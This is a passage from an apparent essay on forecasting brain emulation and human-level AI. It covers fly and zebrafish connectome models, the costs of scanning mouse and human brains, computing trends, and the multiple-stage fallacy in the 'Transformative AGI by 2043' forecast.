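Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the connections from a wiring diagram and used machine learning to fill in some of what it left out. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strongly one type's synapses affect another. They then trained the model on video clips, adjusting these numbers until it could detect how things in the clips were moving.

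The researchers used no recordings of neural activity to build the model, so they could use existing recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 studies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or dark, and they identified the fly's best-known motion detectors.

Both the wiring and the training were necessary. When the model had the wiring but random values for the unknowns, it got light and dark right but did badly on the direction of motion. When it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect, it did badly on both.

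Even the full method left some ambiguity. One of the motion detectors, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. The 50 trained versions fell into three groups. T4c preferred upward movement in the first (average task error 5.297), downward movement in the second (5.316) and neither in the third (5.357). The first group, which matched real flies, had an error less than half a percent lower than the second. Without recordings from real flies, a researcher would have had only this small difference to identify the correct group.

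The method also requires people to know what a circuit is for, and emulation was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades before anyone trained a network to do it. For most of the human cortex, nobody could specify the right task that precisely.

Other studies of the fly show that the same wiring can be interpreted in different ways. Some researchers found short paths between almost any two neurons and inferred that signals might spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead concludes that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons, and that researchers will have to stimulate neurons to find out how far signals travel. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring to predict that six cell types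 help flies see shapes, and offered the prediction for others to test.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%. That matches the result of Shiu's test of 106 cell types, but the accuracy across all the predictions was 91%.

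Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the virtual fly uses only a handful. For example, one sets its speed and two others steer.

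These neurons set the direction and speed for separate controllers, which move the legs. Other researchers had trained the controllers to imitate a walking fly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects them. It calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. The fly also can't learn. The company says its work doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

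Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a convincing walk is poor evidence for a brain model. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well as Eon's.

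The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training as Brunton, but Eon says it used ready-made controllers and hand-set connections. On either account, something other than the fly's connectome produces the leg movements. The connectome helps determine when the fly grooms, feeds or turns, and Shiu's experiments had already tested some of those circuits without a body.

Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model isn't a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Shiu co-wrote, discloses that he owns part of Eon. It requires a minimal emulation to represent different types of cell. Shiu's model probably doesn't meet this requirement, because all its neurons have the same electrical properties.

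### Wiring and activity from the same mouse

In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and mapped the same tissue. It measures about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses, but people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

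In 2025 the MICrONS team reported that neurons responding to similar features of an image are more likely to connect with each other, even compared with other neurons close enough to form a synapse. This was true both within and between visual areas. So the wiring of a mammal's cortex contains information about what its neurons do.

But this is a tendency across many pairs of neurons. The rule helps researchers guess what a neuron's partners respond to only if they already know what that neuron responds to, and it doesn't let them predict how the neuron will react to a particular video. The fly's visual system is an easier case because the same few cell types repeat across the eye in a regular pattern, so Lappalainen and colleagues had only 734 unknowns. Nobody knows whether the cortex can be simplified in a similar way.

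A whole brain would make a better test than a small piece, because researchers testing a piece have to guess what signals reach it from outside. Schons describes a project that recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish as it behaved, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The team needed hundreds of attempts to get one good fish, and expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

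### What the map leaves out

The most serious omission for human-level AI is plasticity. A connectome doesn't contain the rules by which synapses change, and neither Shiu's model nor Lappalainen's has such rules, so Shiu's simulated fly would learn nothing from tasting sugar repeatedly. The minimal emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define doesn't have to learn either, so a model could meet their definition and still be no use as human-level AI.

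The best-documented gap in a wiring diagram is the lack of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. A hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from one that has just eaten, although its wiring is practically the same. A model without neuromodulators can represent the fly in only one internal state. The errors with Usnea and the mismatches in the worm suggest that neuromodulators matter even over short periods.

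There is less evidence about glia. Lappalainen and colleagues list them among the influences on neural activity, and Schons thinks a successful emulation will need some cells that aren't neurons. But the fly models did well without glia, and none of these experiments shows how much accuracy the models lost by leaving them out.

The body and surroundings look easier to supply. The fly connectome that Shiu used stops at the brain. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who worked on the new map, compared earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*). Modellers could use the new map to replace some of Eon's hand-set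 controls with real circuits, but they would still need to know how strongly each motor neuron makes its muscle contract.

Researchers may not have to fill these gaps separately for every brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first working out how structure determines function in small animals, whose brains researchers can record nearly whole, and then applying the results to larger animals.

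### Copying an adult or raising a newborn

How much these gaps matter depends on which brain the model is supposed to copy. A model of an adult would start with the adult's knowledge and skills if the scan accurately captured the strengths of that person's synapses. Typical wiring could be enough for a model of a newborn, because a newborn has learned very little, but the model would also need the right learning rules and drives, a body, and something like a childhood. That childhood might take 20 years at normal speed, or two at ten times normal speed.

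A model of an adult brain needs learning rules too. Without them it would resemble a person who can't form new memories, and it couldn't learn a new job. But small errors in the rules would do less harm than in a model of a newborn brain, which has to use them to learn everything it knows.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals. That may push emulation towards the newborn route. If people store what they know in the details that differ from brain to brain, averaging many brains would erase that knowledge. The resulting emulation could have an adult's anatomy and still need to learn to talk. Its builders would depend on the learning and steering parts that Byrnes describes, though they might copy both without understanding them.

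The successes with the fly mostly concern feeding and grooming, which are largely inborn, so they don't show that researchers can recover what an animal has learned.

### An experiment that would settle more

The 2008 roadmap suggested training an animal before scanning it. With flies, the experiment could go like this:

1. Researchers give 20 flies mild electric shocks along with one of two smells, choosing the smell for each fly at random.
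2. They check that each fly now avoids the right smell, then preserve and scan its brain.
3. A second team, which doesn't know how the flies were trained, builds a model of each brain from its scan and predicts which smell that fly avoided.

Guessing would get about ten right, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The experiment would be a big undertaking, since researchers have so far fully mapped only a few adult fly brains.

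A good score wouldn't be enough by itself, because neuroscientists know roughly where flies store memories of smells, and the second team might find the answer in a few synapses without running a model. The team should also have to predict responses that nobody trained directly, such as how each fly responded to a mixture of the two smells. They could then teach the running models a third smell and see whether the models learn it as quickly as living flies do, which would test the rules of plasticity as well as the stored memory.

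If the models passed, researchers would know that a scan can preserve what an insect has learned, and they would have a good reason to try a mouse next. If the models failed, researchers could repeat the experiment with scans that also label important proteins at the synapses. If the models then passed, that would mean emulation needs a chemical map as well as a wiring diagram, and forecasters would have to add the map to their list of prerequisites.

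## How far scanning, data and computing have come since 2008

The list of prerequisites for emulation has grown since 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a dead brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that can control a body. They list recording separately because a wiring map leaves many of a model's settings unknown and researchers need recordings to check that a finished model behaves like a real brain.

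Scanning, data and computing have all improved greatly, but researchers have made less progress on the 2008 milestones that require interpreting the data.

| 2008 milestone | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth models | Researchers have benchmarks for predicting brain activity, but no agreed test for an emulation |
| The appropriate level of detail | Still unknown |
| Function from scans | Works for some fly circuits, but nobody has a general method |
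| A complete inventory | The worm's wiring is complete, but researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its cells |
| An automated pipeline | Software traces most cells, people correct it, and nobody has automated the step from map to model |
| A partial emulation | The closest cases are circuits in the fly and the zebrafish |
| Worm, insect, mouse, human | No accepted emulation of any of them |

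The zebrafish circuit helps control eye movements. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and used the wiring to predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish. The model therefore captured something typical of the species, but the match doesn't show that it copied the particular fish whose wiring was mapped.

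### Five nervous systems compared

The zebrafish larva is a useful addition to the usual list of animals because its brain is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. The table gives the share of neurons that researchers have recorded simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The costs for the fish and the fly assume $100 per neuron, roughly what recent zebrafish maps cost. The mouse and human costs are worked out below.

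| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped | Share recorded | Most complete model | Next step and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All | About 50% | 136 neurons and a body | Test how every neuron affects the others; thousands of hours, no published budget |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% | Single circuits | Another full map, $10 million |
| Fly | 140,000 | All | About a third of the brain | About 127,400 simplified neurons | Another full map, $14 million |
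| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1% | Whole cortex with estimated wiring | First full map, $0.4 billion to $21 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Under 0.0001% | About 100 neurons | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring | First full map, hundreds of billions of dollars |

Researchers have mapped and recorded much of the brain in small animals, but they still lack a model that anyone accepts as an emulation. A model of the human brain has the full number of neurons, but hardly any of its wiring comes from a map.

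### Recording living brains

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows in response to calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. In 2008 they could follow a few thousand neurons. They can now follow about a million in a mouse's cortex, but only at two frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes.

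Voltage imaging is faster because its proteins respond to the electrical signal itself. One team imaged at least 25,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva more than 200 times a second, though it has presented data from only one fish. Electrodes also detect individual spikes, but from at most several thousand neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has recorded individual spikes from 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The recordings also cover at most a hundredth of the animals' lives.

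The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has historically doubled about every five years. A mouse has about 70 times as many neurons as the largest recording, so the trend would reach a whole mouse brain in about 30 years. It may not continue that far, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no foreseeable technology that would overcome this limit for a whole mouse, and they expect complete recordings of a human brain to stay permanently out of reach.

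For mammals, then, researchers will still have to predict what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry instead of recording their activity. Sandberg and Bostrom called this prerequisite the least understood.

Chemical signals are even harder to record. Chemists have identified 500 to 850 peptides (short chains of amino acids) in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors for only a few.

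### Mapping the wiring

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Most of the saving comes from software that traces neurons from one image to the next, which people once did by hand.

The software has to be extremely accurate. A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses about 50,000 images if each covers a depth of 20 nanometres. Suppose the software loses the fibre once in every 10,000 images. Its chance of following the whole fibre correctly is

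0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

If it makes one mistake in a million images, the chance rises to about 95%. People therefore have to check the results, which is called proofreading, and the amount of work depends heavily on the error rate, even when that rate already looks tiny.

In 2018 a team that traced 120 neurons in a fly's brain needed about 11 hours of human work for each. For the full fly connectome, proofreading took 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in total. Human neurons are bigger and more complicated, and experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. The original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

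Another way to reduce the work is to label the neurons. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, makes neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins, so each cell gets something like a barcode. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling with a single colour. They needn't be unique across the whole brain, as long as fibres that might be confused have different ones.

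### What a mouse connectome would cost

In a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, Jefferis and colleagues estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

The human cortex sample gives a rough check on these figures. At three and a half hours per neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 245 million hours and cost about $7 billion at $30 an hour or $21 billion at $85 an hour.

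Better software would change the total dramatically. If it divides the human work by *k*, then

total cost = imaging + proofreading ÷ *k*

| Reduction in human work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2 billion | $21.3 billion |
| 10 times | $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 100 times | $270 million | $510 million |
| 1,000 times | $207 million | $321 million |

A hundredfold reduction saves billions of dollars, but a further tenfold reduction saves less than $200 million because imaging by then accounts for most of the cost.

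Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software has cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, and that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. At that ratio, a whole mouse brain would cost $400 million to $600 million in total. But their claim is about pieces of brain of around a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 500 times as big. For proofreading a whole mouse brain to cost no more than imaging it, software would have to cut the human work in the 2023 estimate by a factor of 35 to 70. If the work falls only in proportion to the errors, a tenfold drop in errors leaves a bill of $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

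Two American projects are each attempting a larger volume, about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. One is a $33 million effort led by Harvard. Changes in federal research funding seem to have affected it in early 2025, but the technical work appears to be continuing.

### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging it at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, even if software did all the tracing for free. Automated proofreading could therefore make a mouse connectome affordable while a human one remained far too expensive.

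Scanning time is a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, could image a mouse brain in about four years. That is 80 microscope-years, and at that rate a human brain would take about 190,000. They also cite an estimate by Jefferis and colleagues of 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 microscopes working for a decade. Only a handful of facilities worldwide have several such microscopes.

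Expansion microscopy might be a cheaper method. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. The method can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopes mostly can't. If emulation turns out to need a chemical map as well as a wiring map, expansion microscopy could supply both.

One team used it to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take nearly 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another system collects data about 56 times faster, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. Combining the second system's speed with the first's resolution would cut the time to about 16,000 years. The faster microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying the 16,000 needed to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, before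 staff, chemicals and tissue preparation.

That combination doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to a whole human brain. But the calculation shows that a better method could cut the cost of scanning by a factor of a hundred or more, so forecasters shouldn't assume that scanning will always cost what it does with today's electron microscopes.

Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace, but they would still fill about 16 to 22 million drives.

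### Big simulations

Computers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of 14,012 graphics chips. Depending on how often the neurons fired, the model ran between 65 and about 119 times slower than a real brain.

Lu and colleagues had no wiring map to copy, so they estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. Each cube holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans can't show which neurons connect to which. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI recordings, which track changes in blood flow. It matched them fairly well across the cortex, with a correlation of 0.75, but many different wiring patterns could produce the same averages. The model also has far too few synapses. The human neocortex,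 the largest part of the cortex, has about 164 trillion alone.

A simulation's neuron count can also overstate how much of the brain it reproduces. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons on Japan's K supercomputer, all of them in the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its volume. They tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes. Even a perfect model of the cerebellum would have no cortex and couldn't hold a conversation.

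In late 2025 American and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its neurons are more detailed than those in the human-scale models. But researchers have mapped only a tiny part of the mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so this model also depends on estimated wiring. The run shows that a supercomputer could simulate a mouse cortex in detail if the data existed.

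None of these models is an emulation, because nobody has shown that their internal causal processes match those of a particular brain. They are useful tests of computing and give forecasters measurements of speed and memory to replace some of the guesses made in 2008.

### Data and hardware as bottlenecks

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Mineault and colleagues counted roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals in public archives, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour. Recording every neuron in one mouse for an hour would produce 70 million.

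Data from different animals are also hard to combine. Immer and colleagues trained a network to predict activity across a zebrafish's brain, using about 1.4 hours of recordings from one fish. Adding data from two other fish didn't improve its predictions. They tried only one approach, so others might still work, but the result suggests that using more fish won't easily make up for short recordings.

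In Sandberg's 2014 model, by contrast, hardware was the most common bottleneck. The two findings are compatible, because Sandberg was estimating which prerequisite for a human emulation would arrive last, while Zanichelli and colleagues describe what limits models now. Data could be the main problem today even if hardware is the last to be solved, because most of the serious models are of small brains, which don't need big computers.

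The answer also depends on how detailed the neurons have to be. The 2025 hardware estimates for a mouse assume at most five compartments per neuron, and each neuron needs up to 4 million operations per second. Level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, around which Sandberg centred his model, allows more than 10,000 compartments and about 10^11 operations per second for each neuron. If five compartments are enough, a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern chip can perform. A human emulation at the full detail of level 5 would take 10,000 computers as fast as the first exascale machines, which perform about 10^18 operations per second.

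The price of computing has also fallen more slowly than the optimistic half of the 2008 forecast assumed. On the supercomputer trend, $1 million would have bought 10^18 FLOPS by 2019. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially confirmed to reach that speed, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Starting from Frontier, the 2008 trends would bring the price down to $1 million in about 2032 or 2040, depending on the trend. The later date is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 2042, which was based on commodity prices.

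Even a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A leading chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so the model must be spread over at least four to seven chips. Whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to look up that neuron's synapses in memory and send signals to the chips that hold the receiving neurons. The arithmetic is easy, but the chips may spend much of their time waiting for data.

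Jonas and Kording's microchip experiment suggests that more data won't necessarily be enough either. Researchers still have to turn the recordings and maps into correct settings for a model, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

### When researchers expect emulations

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fly within three to eight years (2029 to 2034). It put a human emulation "a few decades" away. Paul Allen, who argued for the complexity brake, co-founded the institute.

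The article gives no calculation for these dates, and they aren't independent of the 2025 review. Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, co-wrote the review, and the article quotes both him and Schons. Like the participants in the 2007 workshop, people who work on emulation may be unusually optimistic about it.

An emulated fly would be a major achievement, but its value for forecasting a human emulation would depend on what it could do. Human emulation would still require more scanning and functional modelling. Researchers have to scan each brain they want to copy. Functional modelling means finding the rules by which neurons respond and change. If those rules are similar across brains of the same species, researchers need to find most of them only once.

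Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that money speeds up scanning more than it speeds up functional modelling. Functional modelling also gets harder over longer timescales. Researchers can describe fairly well how a neuron responds over a few milliseconds. They know much less about how its synapses change over hours and days, partly because the best imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can image each synapse only once.

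If the first fly emulations have fixed synapses, they won't be able to learn. They could then arrive on time without completing most of the functional modelling that human-level AI would require.

### What AI could speed up

AI has already sped up neuroscience by tracing neurons. Better systems could proofread the resulting maps, choose the most informative experiments, fit models to recordings and find patterns that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. They might also design better sensors and microscopes.

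These improvements would shorten only part of the work. If *P* is the time taken by physical steps that can't overlap with the rest, *A* is the time taken by analysis and design, and AI does the analysis *k* times faster, the project takes

*P* + *A* ÷ *k*

Suppose a human emulation would take 30 years, with 10 spent on physical work and 20 on analysis. AI that analysed data ten times faster would cut the total to 12 years. Even instant analysis would leave the 10 years of physical work, unless the AI also found quicker experiments or the project ran more of them at once.

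Some physical steps are easy to do in parallel. A factory can make thousands of microscopes, and laboratories can image thousands of pieces of tissue at once. Other steps can't be sped up this way, because chemicals have to soak into the tissue, gels have to set and swell, and neurons grown in a dish need weeks or months to mature. Observing how a synapse changes over a week of learning also takes a week.

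The steps also have to happen in order. Researchers need to know which molecules matter before they can label them, and they would want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. If they later found they had needed another protein label, they couldn't go back to the intact brain. Even on a hypothetical and very optimistic schedule, with instant analysis and no failures, six months of experiments on neurons, six months for a mouse and a year for the human scan would take two years.

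Simulations could replace some experiments. Researchers might model the molecules in a single synapse to work out how it changes, which would take far less computing than modelling a whole brain in the same detail. They would still have to check the results against real synapses.

An AI that could do all of the analysis and design by itself would probably already count as human-level AI, so an emulation finished with its help would come second. Emulation could come first only if less capable systems, such as the software that now traces neurons, provided enough help.

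## Can a list of prerequisites give a trustworthy date?

Even if every estimate on a list of prerequisites is reasonable, a forecaster can combine them wrongly and get a total that is ten times too high or too low. This can happen with any list, but people who disagree with a forecast usually argue about the individual estimates.

### How the same estimates give different totals

If three independent technologies each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5%. A long list gives a low combined probability even when every step looks fairly likely. For ten independent steps with an 80% chance each, the combined probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

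Technologies are rarely independent, though. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous or poor. Each technology has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050 if funding is generous and a 20% chance if it is poor. That is still 50% overall, but the chance that all three are ready is now

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

A forecaster can get the same answer with conditional probabilities, by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

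P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In this example the three factors are 50%, 68% and 76%. They rise because each success is evidence that funding is generous. Someone who used 50% for all three would be ignoring that evidence.

| Version of the three-item list | Chance of success by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Independent items | 12.5% |
| Items linked through funding, as above | 26% |
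| Items that always succeed or fail together | 50% |
| Independent items, plus a second independent route of the same kind | 23% |
| Independent items, plus a fourth that the forecaster forgot, also at 50% | 6% |

If a forecaster knows only the separate probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the total can lie anywhere from

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)) to min(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*)

If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. It is highest when the steps succeed or fail together, and lowest when success at one step makes failure at another more likely, as can happen when projects compete for the same money.

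### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, as *multiple stage fallacy* recounts. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

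Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low. The mistake was probably in the last two stages. Silver should have estimated Trump's chances in each by assuming he had already passed the first four, and on that assumption 50% was too pessimistic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. According to a comment of his quoted in *the multiple stage fallacy*, he had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". He gives three reasons why it makes events look too unlikely:

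- People use ordinary probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't change their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman.
- They treat a stage as required when there is another way to reach the goal.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can push the total towards zero by adding stages.

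The formula for conditional probabilities is always correct, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method, which he calls "doomed". To show how badly it can go, he used Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman accepted that people can misuse the method but didn't give it up. Businesses use the same arithmetic to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works fairly well. But they can measure how many people get past each stage, while AI forecasters have to guess.

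Optimists can make the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose somebody lists six routes to a goal, gives each a 20% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. But if all six depend on the same missing idea, the chance might be only 20%.

### A 0.4% chance by 2043

The best-known long list of prerequisites for human-level AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They estimated the probability that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They gave each step on the list a probability that assumes the steps above it have succeeded.

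| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
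| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first five rows multiply to 1.1%, so the forecast would be very low even without wars, pandemics or other disruptions.

The definition accounts for much of this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that even an AI with superhuman abilities wouldn't qualify if it were too expensive. Human-level AI, as defined at the start, only has to do intellectual work and could be rare and costly, so it doesn't need cheap robots or a huge expansion of chip factories. The first row of the table is the closest to that definition. Sanders explained it as algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Someone could accept every number in the table and still give human-level AI a far better chance than 0.4%.

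### The dispute over the ten steps

Christiano argued in the published discussion that the steps aren't separate requirements, because better algorithms need fewer chips and a more capable AI can work with less capable robots. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by working out the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all five are.

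Sanders answered that the estimates were conditional. His forecast for chip production, for example, would have been much lower than 46% if he hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps. Christiano replied, correctly, that this didn't answer his objection. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the correct chance that all ten things happen, but AI might still arrive on time without one of them.

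Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had partly allowed for this by trying to choose steps general enough to apply to any kind of algorithm and by averaging over a wide range of possible computing requirements. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he noticed the averaging. But the list has no similar allowance for the quality of robots, which also depends on how clever the AI is.

The rows about disruption have a different problem, which is that they count only delays. Sanders explained that 70% is the chance that no war delays AI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano thought this made war a reason to expect AI later, not a separate event, and said the list should also include reasons to expect it sooner. Another commenter guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had about a 20% chance of making AI by 2043 more likely. The table has a row for the harm a war might do, but any boost to AI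 would have to be included in the other estimates, where it is easy to forget.

The 16% for running costs is based partly on the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching it would take roughly a million operations a second for each synapse. Christiano objected that on this estimate, matching the visual cortex would take millions of times more computing than anybody had ever used, yet programs already equalled people at many visual tasks. Sanders said a figure 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to that row. The other nine rows would hardly change, so the total would be between 0.65% and 0.9%.

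Sanders and Christiano agreed that their biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up AI research. Christiano expects automated research to bring the other steps forward. If it does, success at the early steps makes the later ones much more likely, and the overall probability could be many times higher. Sanders doubts that labour is the main limit. He said that automating half the work of a 400-person company would let it do the work of 800 people, but it would still be short of chips for its experiments. He added that an AI can't help build the chip factories needed for its own training, though earlier, weaker systems might.

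Sanders also defended the low total as "precisely our uncertainty about the future", which is the weakest part of his defence. Somebody who knew nothing about ten steps might give each a 50% chance and end up 99.9% sure that the goal would not be reached. Ignorance about each step justifies that much confidence only if the steps are separate and all necessary, which Christiano disputed.

### The 2043 list since 2023

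None of the ten rows has a final answer yet. The evidence since 2023 has been most favourable to the first three, which concern software and its costs. AI systems can now do much longer tasks, and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra expected. The price of matching the language model GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell about 280-fold in the two years after November 2022. That doesn't settle the row about running costs, because GPT-3.5 was not equivalent to a person.

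In 2023 Sanders cited driverless cars as an example of slow learning, because they had taken longer than teenagers to learn to drive despite enormous investment. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but they needed far more driving practice than a teenager does. Their success shows that a slow learner can become useful, but not that AI learns faster than people.

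Robots have progressed less. Some can tidy homes they haven't seen before, but nobody sells one that can do most physical jobs. Technology companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. This makes the prerequisite in the row about chips and electricity look more likely to be met, though it requires far more growth than that.

No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI so far, but this hardly changes the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance of avoiding all three kinds of disruption over about 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, three years without a disruption raise that chance to 65% and their overall forecast from 0.40% to 0.43%.

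Better news about software would raise the total more. As an illustration, raising the first three rows to 90%, 70% and 50% gives a total of 3.3%, about eight times the original. Anyone who thinks the chance is 30% or more has to change the later rows as well, or reject the way the list combines the rows.

### The record of AI predictions

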